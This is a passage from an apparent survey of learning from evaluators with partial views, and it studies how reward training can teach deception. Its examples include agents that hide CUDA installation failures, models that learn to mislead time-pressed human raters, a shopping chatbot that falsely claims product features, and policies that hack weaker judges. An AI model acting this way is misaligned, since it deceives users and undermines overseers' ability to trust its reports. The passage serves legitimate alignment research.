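Bartók and colleagues did not classify some games with redundant actions when the environment is an adversary. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) extended the classification to all finite games, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed a logarithmic factor from the bound for easy games. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gave the same thresholds for games where losses and signals are linear functions of an unknown vector.

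Global observability closely resembles the rank test for evaluators who see only logs. The ranks of Γ and B·Γ are equal exactly when every row of Γ is a linear combination of rows of B·Γ. The learner can then calculate the return of any trajectory from the evaluator's opinions of logs, much as the reviewer calculates a loss difference from signals. The unknown is the evaluator's reward function in the rank test and the frequency of outcomes in global observability.

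The comparison also suggests that the rank test can be stricter than necessary. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), the learner only has to estimate differences between actions that could turn out to be best. Suppose every installation lands at random on one of two disks, the log doesn't show which, and the evaluator correctly gives each disk a probability of one half. The learner cannot tell whether the user prefers one disk, so the rank test fails. But no policy can influence the choice of disk, so this ambiguity never affects which policy is best.

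The rank test also ignores the loss from collecting informative trajectories. The return in the NumPy example is identifiable only because the agent sometimes tries to install NumPy without Python, which always fails. These failed attempts resemble the costly inspection. A learner that had to make them while working for a user would face the tradeoff of a hard game, but in a disposable test environment they would do little harm.

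### Rewards that the learner sometimes cannot see

Monitored Markov decision processes apply a similar idea to tasks with many steps. The environment always produces a reward, but a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. For example, a supervisor may go home while the task stays the same. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that the agent knows the state and may lack only the reward, whereas in the usual partially observed problem it does not know the state.

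The agent may have to give up some reward to get this information. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. An agent that assumes the best about anything unknown treats the small coin as if it could be as valuable as the large one. It takes the small coin because it is closer and never presses the button.

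When some rewards can never be observed, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for the policy that would be best if each of those rewards had its lowest possible value. Their algorithm must first explore enough to learn which rewards it can observe, because an agent that assumed the worst from the start would avoid places it had not yet examined. They prove the first finite-data bound for monitored Markov decision processes, including those where some rewards stay hidden forever. The resulting policy can still miss large rewards. If a path leads to either a treasure or a snake and the agent can never find out which, it will avoid the path even if the treasure is there.

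The theory assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing, but an evaluator who reads a log guesses at what is missing. In the CUDA example, suppose the evaluator instead scored each state separately and left a blank whenever they could not tell whether the agent had stopped or hidden a failure. The learner would find the reward for stopping in episodes with unambiguous logs, but it would never receive a score for a hidden failure. If it assumed the worst about hidden failures, it would choose ordinary logging at p = 0.5 and stopping at p = 0.1, the best policy in each case.

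### The missing finite-data guarantee

The models differ in who lacks which information:

| Model | What the learner lacks | What the evaluator lacks | Guarantee with finite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | nothing, if it knows B | part of the trajectory | none |
| Zolnouri and Cayci | the state and an exact model | the state | for the reward weights |
| Kausik and colleagues | the evaluator's internal state | nothing | for the value the feedback reflects |
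| Siththaranjan and colleagues | context behind the feedback | nothing | none |
| Bartók and colleagues | the outcome and the loss | no evaluator | for regret |
| Kazemipour and colleagues | some rewards | no evaluator | for the worst-case policy |

None of these results combines a learner that sees everything, an evaluator who sees only part of it, and a finite-data guarantee for the true return. Such a guarantee is easy to derive in a small model with a known B and no ambiguity. The learner estimates the evaluator's opinion of each log with some sampling error, and converting opinions into returns multiplies that error by at most 1/m, where m is the smallest factor by which B scales any change in returns. A guarantee is harder to derive when the learner has to estimate the evaluator's beliefs and represents returns with a neural network.

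The second half of Zolnouri and Cayci's proof might carry over to this case, because it requires only that the features' error be limited, whatever its source. A learner that sees everything could use features that describe what it thinks the evaluator believes. But the bound gives little weight to errors in directions where the features hardly vary between comparisons. If the evaluator cannot distinguish two reward functions, the difference between them lies in such a direction, so the bound could be small while the learner is still badly wrong about hidden failures. A guarantee for the true return would also need a measure, such as m, of how strongly each difference in returns affects the evaluator's opinions.

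## Changing what the evaluator sees or can ask

Developers can also improve the evaluator's information without changing the learner. They can redesign the log, have some episodes inspected in full, or ask the trained system about what the evaluator didn't see.

In the CUDA example with p = 0.1 and r = 1, making the evaluator more suspicious helps little without better information. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so more suspicion only replaces hidden failures with needless installations.

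### Redesigning the log

Suppose the operating system adds the line "agent stopped" for every step after the agent has finished (state T). If the agent stops after the drivers, this line appears directly below the report on the drivers. If the agent instead tries CUDA and hides the failure, a blank step separates the report from this line. The two trajectories that used to leave an empty log now differ in the same way.

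The only log that is still ambiguous is the one for a working CUDA installation, which doesn't show whether the agent had suppressed errors. The return is 11 in either case, so the evaluator's average is also 11. Apparent and true returns now agree for all eight trajectories, and p_H no longer affects the calculation. The standard learner ranks the policies correctly and trains the agent to stop. At p = 0.5 it would choose CUDA with ordinary logging, which is also correct.

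The rank of B·Γ rises from 4 to 5, but the rank of Γ is 6, so feedback still doesn't determine the separate values of successes with ordinary logging and successes with suppressed errors. The standard learner gives both kinds their average value, which happens to be correct. A belief-aware learner could still go wrong by moving value from the first kind to the second. If p_W = 0.5 and p = 0.5, moving more than half a point makes suppression look best. At p = 0.1, it would take more than 44 points.

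A different redesign would show the evaluator, after each success, whether the agent had suppressed errors. This also removes one dimension of ambiguity, but the evaluator still cannot tell stops from hidden failures. The table compares the standard learner's results at p = 0.1.

| Log | Evaluator's suspicion | Dimensions of ambiguity | What the agent does after the drivers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
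| original | 0.5 | 2 | tries CUDA, hides failures | −3.4 |
| original | 0.9 | 2 | tries CUDA with ordinary logging | −2.5 |
| also shows suppression after a success | 0.5 | 1 | tries CUDA, hides failures | −3.4 |
| also shows when the agent stops | any | 1 | stops | 1 |

For a standard learner, then, the log only needs to separate trajectories that differ in worth. Thousands of extra lines would not help if an innocent stop still looked like a hidden failure. The rank test instead measures what a learner that knows B could work out, and by that measure the two redesigns are equally good.

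The new line helps only if the agent can't write it. If the agent could print "agent stopped" during a hidden failure, the old ambiguity would return. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar general argument about systems that communicate only in text. It proves that a supervisor with limited means of checking can't distinguish an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly, and it recommends signals that the model can't independently control under standard training. For the CUDA agent, one such signal would be a command history that it has no permission to edit.

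Partial improvements in what the evaluator sees may help only a learner that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs. Emmons described a case to Filan in which the evaluator sees that the agent tried to install something but never sees whether it worked. A standard learner would give silent successes and silent failures the same return. A learner given the evaluator's expectations could distinguish them, provided the evaluator expected failure more often after some logs than after others.

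Emmons advised giving evaluators better tools for probing what an agent did on a computer or the internet. Developers have to pay to build these tools, and evaluators have to spend time using them. Evaluators can also see more by waiting to judge until the consequences have appeared.

### Buying a few complete judgments

Inspecting every episode in full would usually cost too much, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few fully informed judgments with many cheap ones based on partial observations, as an alternative to modelling the evaluator's beliefs. They cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which reports an experiment on how to divide a fixed budget between good and bad labels.

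The tasks were yes-or-no questions made from standard language benchmarks. The cheap labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters, trained on 8,000 correct answers. The expensive labels were the benchmarks' own answers. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, was trained first on cheap labels and then on expensive ones. Each expensive label had an invented price of $1, and each cheap label $0.10. The table gives the best mixture of labels at each budget, averaged over three benchmarks.

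| Budget | Share of labels that are cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only cheap labels works best with a small budget, and buying only expensive ones works best with a large budget. In between, a mixture does better than either alone. The cheap labels first move the model in the right direction, but after enough of them, an extra dollar helps more when spent on expensive labels. At $257, a mixture in which 90% of the labels are cheap contains roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 expensive ones, so about half the money goes to each kind.

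Two refinements helped at particular budgets. At $65, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. At $257, using the expensive labels on the questions the model was least certain about after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Larger models needed fewer expensive labels. On a broad knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten expensive labels, so cheap labels were never worth buying for it. Mallen and Belrose regard their results on scale as weak evidence, and they note that pretraining already covers most benchmark skills.

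A larger model trained on a small model's labels can treat some of the wrong ones as noise if it can already partly do the task. But the evaluator of the CUDA agent, who reads only a log, misjudges every hidden failure in the same direction, so nothing in the evaluator's labels looks like noise.

With the original log and r = 1, β = 1 and p_H = 0.5, an evaluator who sees only the logs prefers a hidden failure to a visible one in 88.1% of comparisons, while one who sees everything prefers it in 26.9%. If a learner pools the two kinds of answers, it ranks the hidden failure lower only when more than 62% of them come from full inspections. If it instead uses only the full inspections to compare these failures, about 20 put the estimated gap between them two standard errors from zero. A few inspections can therefore be enough, but only if the learner knows which judgments came from them and lets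 those override log-only judgments of the same episodes.

The choice of which episodes to inspect also matters. A learner trained on cheap labels may not be uncertain about hidden failures, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to an inspector could miss them. A developer could instead inspect episodes whose logs fit several possible courses of events that differ greatly in value.

Later work has mostly used uncertainty to choose what to label. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that asks experts only where cheap model-written labels are uncertain. The paper reports that, on a media bias task, this saved about 14% of the expert labels with one language model and 8% with another. Routing each article to the more suitable of the two models saved about 42%, with an error rate of 4.6%. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*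 (2026) defines the problem as choosing a fixed number of states for reward labels so that the policy learned from them has the highest return.

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies whether to collect preferences, at a cost of 1, or true outcomes, at a higher cost ρ. It assumes that the true outcome and the two options determine which option the evaluator prefers. This assumption fails for an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, since their preference can go against the true outcome.

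*MemReward* (2026) tests reinforcement learning with true rewards for some cases and predicted rewards for the rest. The average score was 2.10 points below full supervision when 20% of cases had true rewards, and 0.48 points below when 70% did. Flipping 30% of the predicted rewards at random lowered a smaller model's score by only 0.72 points. But random flips affect honest and dishonest work alike, so we can learn little from this result about errors that always favour hidden failures.

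### Asking the trained system

Even a complete record may not be enough if the evaluator can't interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser measurements to an operator who can't read them. The drone's software may still have a good estimate of an object's distance. An abstract for a talk by Paul Christiano, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explains how such knowledge could arise. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may infer the positions and speeds of objects because this improves its predictions.

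If the system could report what it had inferred, the evaluator would no longer depend on the log. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a system to do this. The usual illustration, also given in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planner uses the model to find actions whose predicted footage looks good, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, since this helps it predict the footage, but the footage doesn't reveal the tampering.

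Friedl and colleagues turn this into a formal problem. A solution is a training strategy that produces an agent that answers questions about every variable in its environment, remains capable when conditions change, and is honest. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. For example, an agent with a broken wind gauge could give an answer about the wind that is honest but not truthful.

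Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they don't see the agent's beliefs. They can reward true answers, but only to questions they can check. Rewarding such answers looks promising, because Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest.

An agent can earn full reward either by honestly reporting what it believes or by acting as an evaluation simulator, which reports what the evaluator will believe. Suppose an evaluator with p_H = 0.3 reads a log that mentions only the drivers and asks the CUDA agent whether it tried to install CUDA. The evaluator thinks the agent probably stopped, so it rewards the answer "no". An agent that hid a failure would lose the reward by admitting it. Friedl and colleagues generalise this case in Theorem 5.1, showing that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that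 the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator.

The developers could respond by asking only about episodes they have inspected in full. Both kinds of agent then give the same correct answers throughout training and differ only later, when the evaluator cannot check. By Theorem 5.2, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training may produce the simulator.

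This result rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no probability that honesty will fail. It also depends on the indifference, whereas ordinary training favours some solutions over others. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so training could produce honest reporting if that were simpler than simulating the evaluator, though nobody has shown that it is. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on behaviour, so it does not apply to methods that examine the network's internals. For example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) looks for patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even where its output does not.

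Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try a partial solution in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. When the model is used, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator, in the hope that the model will behave as such an evaluator would want. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. The prompt described the level of s, which was between 0.5 and 1.5. When tested with a prompt that set s to zero, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

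This falls short of revealing a hidden event. Whenever s was below 1, training already rewarded the model for correcting the user, and the prompt indicated when this was the case. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, on sums that anyone can check. To apply the method to the CUDA agent, a developer would also need to describe how reliable each judgment was.

The problem remains open in 2026. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and their formal version assumes that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables, although an advanced system might use concepts that match no human question. They call for practical training methods, tests on models with known hidden knowledge, and studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he is leading the Alignment Research Center again and making what he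 calls an ambitious bet on mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which he hopes to use to detect misalignment.

### An assistant that shares the user's goal

In the models so far, training favours whatever the evaluator rates highly. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, instead study an assistant that shares the user's goal but must learn what it is. The user and the assistant both act and receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. Each may see things that the other doesn't. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward. RLHF can be modelled as a game of this kind in which the user can only choose between two trajectories.

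Such an assistant can have good reason to reveal its failures. In one example, it installs CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The user can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns the log on, because the user's next decision affects the reward they share.

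An assistant interferes with observations if it chooses an action when another would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given the user more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the user sees everything the assistant sees, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, because a user with more information can always ignore some of it.

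**Passing on what only the assistant knows.** In one example, a user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions. The assistant can see which are compatible with the other software, but it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the three incompatible versions. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant hides something.

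Whether this counts as hiding depends on what the user knows about the assistant. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. The incentive to interfere through single actions also disappears if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages without penalty, although real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

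**Finding out what the user wants.** A user is choosing between two computers in a cluster. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the processor's brand. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a computer for the user. Both of today's computers are CPU machines, so if the assistant describes them accurately, the user's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. The assistant can learn the more important preference by making one computer look like a GPU machine.

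Suppose the right type of computer is worth 10 and the right brand 1. With an accurate description, the user gets the right brand today, and the assistant later guesses the right type half the time, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. With the false description, the user gets the right brand half the time, and the assistant later always chooses the right type, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

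Here, the incentive to interfere goes away only if the user sends the information, either in a message or by encoding it in today's choice. Messages from the assistant to the user don't remove it. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with free communication in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the user takes observations at face value. Standard RLHF would not get the same benefit from asking a question. Emmons explained to Filan that a standard learner has no mechanism for carrying the answer over to other episodes and just favours the trajectories with the best ratings.

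**Making a choice easier.** A user must choose between two command options without knowing which is better. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option. After reading the summary, the user expects the better option to be worth 4.

If the user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the summary gives an average reward of 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93, while the manual gives 0.5 × 1 × σ(1) + 0.5 × 7 × σ(7) ≈ 3.86. The summary does better because the user makes many mistakes when only 1 point seems to be at stake, and the summary makes those choices seem more important. Neither player has private information in this example, so the incentive to provide the summary comes entirely from the user's errors. This result depends on errors becoming rarer as the stakes rise. Emmons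 and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

They also simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for only some of them. The assistant can hide products before the user chooses. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more hiding helped, up to a point, because hiding a product also discarded what the user knew about it.

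Whether hiding products helps depends on how well the user chooses. When the assistant knows its number for two of the products and hides all but the one it expects to be best, the user gets about 1.21 on average. That is better than the 1.0 a user would average by choosing at random from the full list, but worse than the 1.33 a user would average by always picking the product with the highest visible number.

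### Withheld information as evidence of misalignment

An assistant that withholds information may therefore fully share the user's goal. The assistant that shortens the list of versions and the agent that redirects CUDA errors both hide lines from the user, and the missing lines alone don't show which of them is misaligned. But the shorter list raises the user's true reward, whereas hiding the error messages at p = 0.5 raises the agent's apparent value by 1 and lowers the true value by 0.5.

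Whether a false statement by the assistant counts as deception is debatable. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. But in the cluster example, a user who takes the description at face value believes something false, and the assistant chose the description for its effect on the user's choice. Many people would call that deception, even though the assistant shares the user's goal. They might also object to being tested in this way, which the example's rewards don't account for.

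These results apply to assistants that already share the user's goal, and don't cover how to train one. If developers trained an assistant on ratings of its logs, the incentive to raise apparent value would return. The examples also assume optimal play, and finding an optimal pair of policies is computationally intractable in general.

A developer who finds an assistant withholding information can still test the innocent explanations. If the assistant seems to be passing on private knowledge, the developer can give it a clear way to state that knowledge. If it seems to be probing the user's preferences, the user can state them. Withholding that continues afterwards is stronger evidence of misalignment. It isn't proof, because the theorems guarantee only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference, and because reading messages still takes the user time. Emmons and colleagues suggest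 that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the list of CUDA versions, it would be enough for the assistant to say that it had removed three incompatible ones and give the user an option to show them.

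## Comparing the predictions with trained systems

The theory predicts how a trained policy changes when the evaluator's information changes and everything else stays the same. To test this, an experimenter has to vary what the evaluator sees or believes, train a system in each condition, and measure both how good its work looks to the evaluator and how good it actually is. The experiment also needs a reference policy, because deceptive inflation and overjustification are defined by comparing two policies. Nobody knows the best policy for a realistic task, so the nearest substitute is a system trained on true outcomes from the same starting point, with the same algorithm and budget. The system before training is a weaker reference, since a policy can improve on its starting point and still inflate its performance.

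Many experiments score work only as right or wrong, which makes the two errors easy to count. If right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the evaluator either approves or rejects each answer, Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. It follows that

approval − correctness = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

evaluator's error rate = Ē⁺ + Ē⁻

Anyone who knows how approval, correctness and the error rate changed can therefore work out how each kind of error changed.

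### Sweeps with a synthetic evaluator

Lang and colleagues trained the standard learner on the CUDA and NumPy examples with a synthetic evaluator, using many combinations of the penalty r and the evaluator's suspicion p_H or trust p_D. Installations succeeded half the time. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from suppressing errors to ordinary logging exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results mostly matched the theory too, but in four cases the agent chose verbose logging when it was predicted to stop after installing Python.

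These exceptions probably occurred because the learner stored one reward per state, as in the belief-aware runs. No state rewards can reproduce the apparent returns in the NumPy example. State rewards make a visible NumPy failure worse than stopping by the same amount with and without Python, but to the evaluator it looks worse by 1 point without Python and by 1 + 5p_D points with it.

Suppose p_D = 0.4, r = 1 and Python is worth 1. Stopping after Python then has an apparent value of 3 and verbose logging has 2.5, so the theory predicts stopping. The two losses in apparent value from a visible failure differ by 2 points. A fit that gave every comparison equal weight would spread this discrepancy over the four trajectories involved, half a point each. Stopping after Python would fall to 2.5. A visible failure after Python would rise from 0 to 0.5, which would raise verbose logging to 2.75.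 The learner would then choose verbose logging, as it did in all four exceptions.

Lang and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives comparisons unequal weights, so the actual numbers would differ. The CUDA example has no such conflict. If this explanation is right, the exceptions should lie just above the predicted threshold and disappear for a learner that stores one return per trajectory.

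Like the belief-aware runs, the sweeps test only the theory's account of the learner, not its account of evaluators.

### Human evaluators with little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the main early study with people. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Each evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The study checked the evaluators' verdicts against those of readers without a time limit in the first task, and against an average of 34 tests per problem in the second.

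The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students' own testing, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table apply the equations above, assuming that correctness did not change at all.

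| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Implied change in Ē⁺ (points) | Implied change in Ē⁻ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | +11 | +5 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | +8 | −1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14 | 0 |

Overestimation and approval were both higher after training than before, which is deceptive inflation. Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, from 46.7% to 70.2% and from 29.6% to 47.9% on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rate differs from Ē⁺, which also depends on how often the model is wrong.

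Less careful evaluation probably doesn't explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Training the model on true correctness with the same method made it more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

The study provides less evidence about evaluators' beliefs. Evaluators gave their confidence in steps of 25 percentage points, but Wen and colleagues set the payments to discourage answers of 50%. For that reason they warn against reading the answers as probabilities, so a modeller couldn't use them to fill in a belief matrix.

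### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The model in training received the story, but shortened so much that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

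They then reran the setting with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other settings or repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to check.

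Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design. A reward model without the story is an extreme case of an evaluator who can't see what matters. But in Lang and colleagues' model the policy has full information, whereas in this experiment it usually lacked the relevant part of the story too. No feedback could have taught it to answer questions about the missing part. The rerun restored the story to both models, so it doesn't show how much the reward model's lack of the story contributed.

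The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but they are only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a system whose developers had given both models the information they needed.

### Showing the evaluator the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying only the evaluator's information. A chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. The true utility is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

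A simulated shopper rated the conversation under one of three conditions. It gave its rating immediately, after receiving limited information about how the purchase had turned out (partial hindsight), or after seeing the full outcome. With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. At the end of training, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true utility was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight led to a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18.

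The training ratings came from a language model, but Liang and colleagues also tested two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
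|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| ratings with partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The change between the two ratings measures how much people overestimated each chatbot on the rating scale. They had overrated the misleading chatbot by 1.09 points on average and the honest one by almost nothing. The definition of deceptive inflation also requires the misleading chatbot to look better than the honest one, and the evidence for that is thin. Before the outcome, people rated it only 0.05 points higher, while individual ratings varied by about a point, which suggests that they mostly failed to tell the two chatbots apart rather than preferring the misleading one.

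The experiment falls outside Lang and colleagues' model in two ways. The chatbot tells the evaluator directly what it supposedly found, which their model excludes for simplicity. The shopper also acts on the advice, so a false statement changes the true outcome as well as the rating. In the CUDA example, by contrast, suppressing an error message doesn't make the installation more likely to fail.

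### Limited sight or limited skill

Other recent experiments keep the evaluator's view fixed and vary its ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with a second model as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a half-billion-parameter policy after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family.

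| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 35 → 91 |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 24 → 66 |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 14 → 25 |

All three judges read the same kind of text, so the differences between them must come from skill. In one case, a bigger policy wrote a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge accepted it. Nothing was hidden from this judge, so a fuller record would not have helped it.

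Wang also trained both policies on the true answers. This raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, whereas none of the judges produced a clear improvement. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain within 150 steps even with the true answers, so its flat accuracy under the largest judge is not evidence that the judge held it back. The steep falls in accuracy under the weaker judges are still evidence against those judges.

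*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports severe reward hacking with judges that did not reason before giving a verdict. With reasoning judges, the policies kept improving when evaluated by a stronger model, but that model is also only a judge, so the experiment doesn't establish the true quality of the answers.

As Emmons suggested to Filan, a modeller can treat a fact as unobserved if the evaluator can't work it out. The results above then fit the theory loosely, because training still favours whatever looks best. But to predict when a policy will switch to a worse behaviour, the modeller would have to specify what each judge believes about each solution, which these experiments don't measure.

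A robotics experiment has a better reference policy. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores eight camera frames, while the simulator recorded which drawer actually opened. In a control condition, the robot trained on the simulator's measure of success.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
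|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with edited frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The Robometer-trained policy clearly improved on its starting point. Compared with the control, however, it got higher scores from Robometer and opened the wrong drawer more often, as the definition of deceptive inflation requires. Its success rate was also 3.7 points lower than the control's, but the uncertainty interval for that difference reaches zero. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures made up 24.2% of trials after Robometer training and 10.0% after control training.

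Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the low scores of the attempts that wrong-drawer failures replaced. Most early attempts barely moved anything, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored higher. Training therefore turned poor attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer did not rank wrong-drawer failures above successes. Before training on a second task, they used the same reasoning to predict that a robot stacking cubes would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

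Robometer's errors seem to come more from misinterpreting the frames than from missing information, because the frames generally show which drawer moved. Luo and colleagues fixed the problem by re-rendering the frames with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This supports the explanation because the edited frames contained less information than the originals, and an evaluator that understood the originals would not have needed the change.

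Evaluators in robotics can also see only part of what happened. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for physical tasks, describes a method that weights robot training by a model's estimates of progress. The method helped on four of seven tasks and hurt on two, which its developers blamed on an overhead camera that could not show progress properly. Each task had only ten trials, so this evidence is only suggestive.

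### Looking for overjustification

There is much less evidence for overjustification. The most familiar possible example is needless length. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Singhal and others in which a model trained on a reward learned from votes on a question-and-answer site wrote longer answers of lower quality. This would be overjustification if evaluators had underrated good short answers and the extra text had corrected their opinion. But the reward model may have learned only that long answers tend to get votes. It would then reward length whether or not the extra text was informative, which is an ordinary bias. Length also doesn't always explain why answers persuade. In one of Wang's conditions, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, and the other wrong answers averaged 183.

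A closer parallel is the "legibility tax", the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. The model gives up some true performance to make its work easier to judge, much like the agent that uses verbose logging. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form. It also notes that in the ordinary version of the training, the model did not reason before writing its solution, which alone could have lowered its accuracy.

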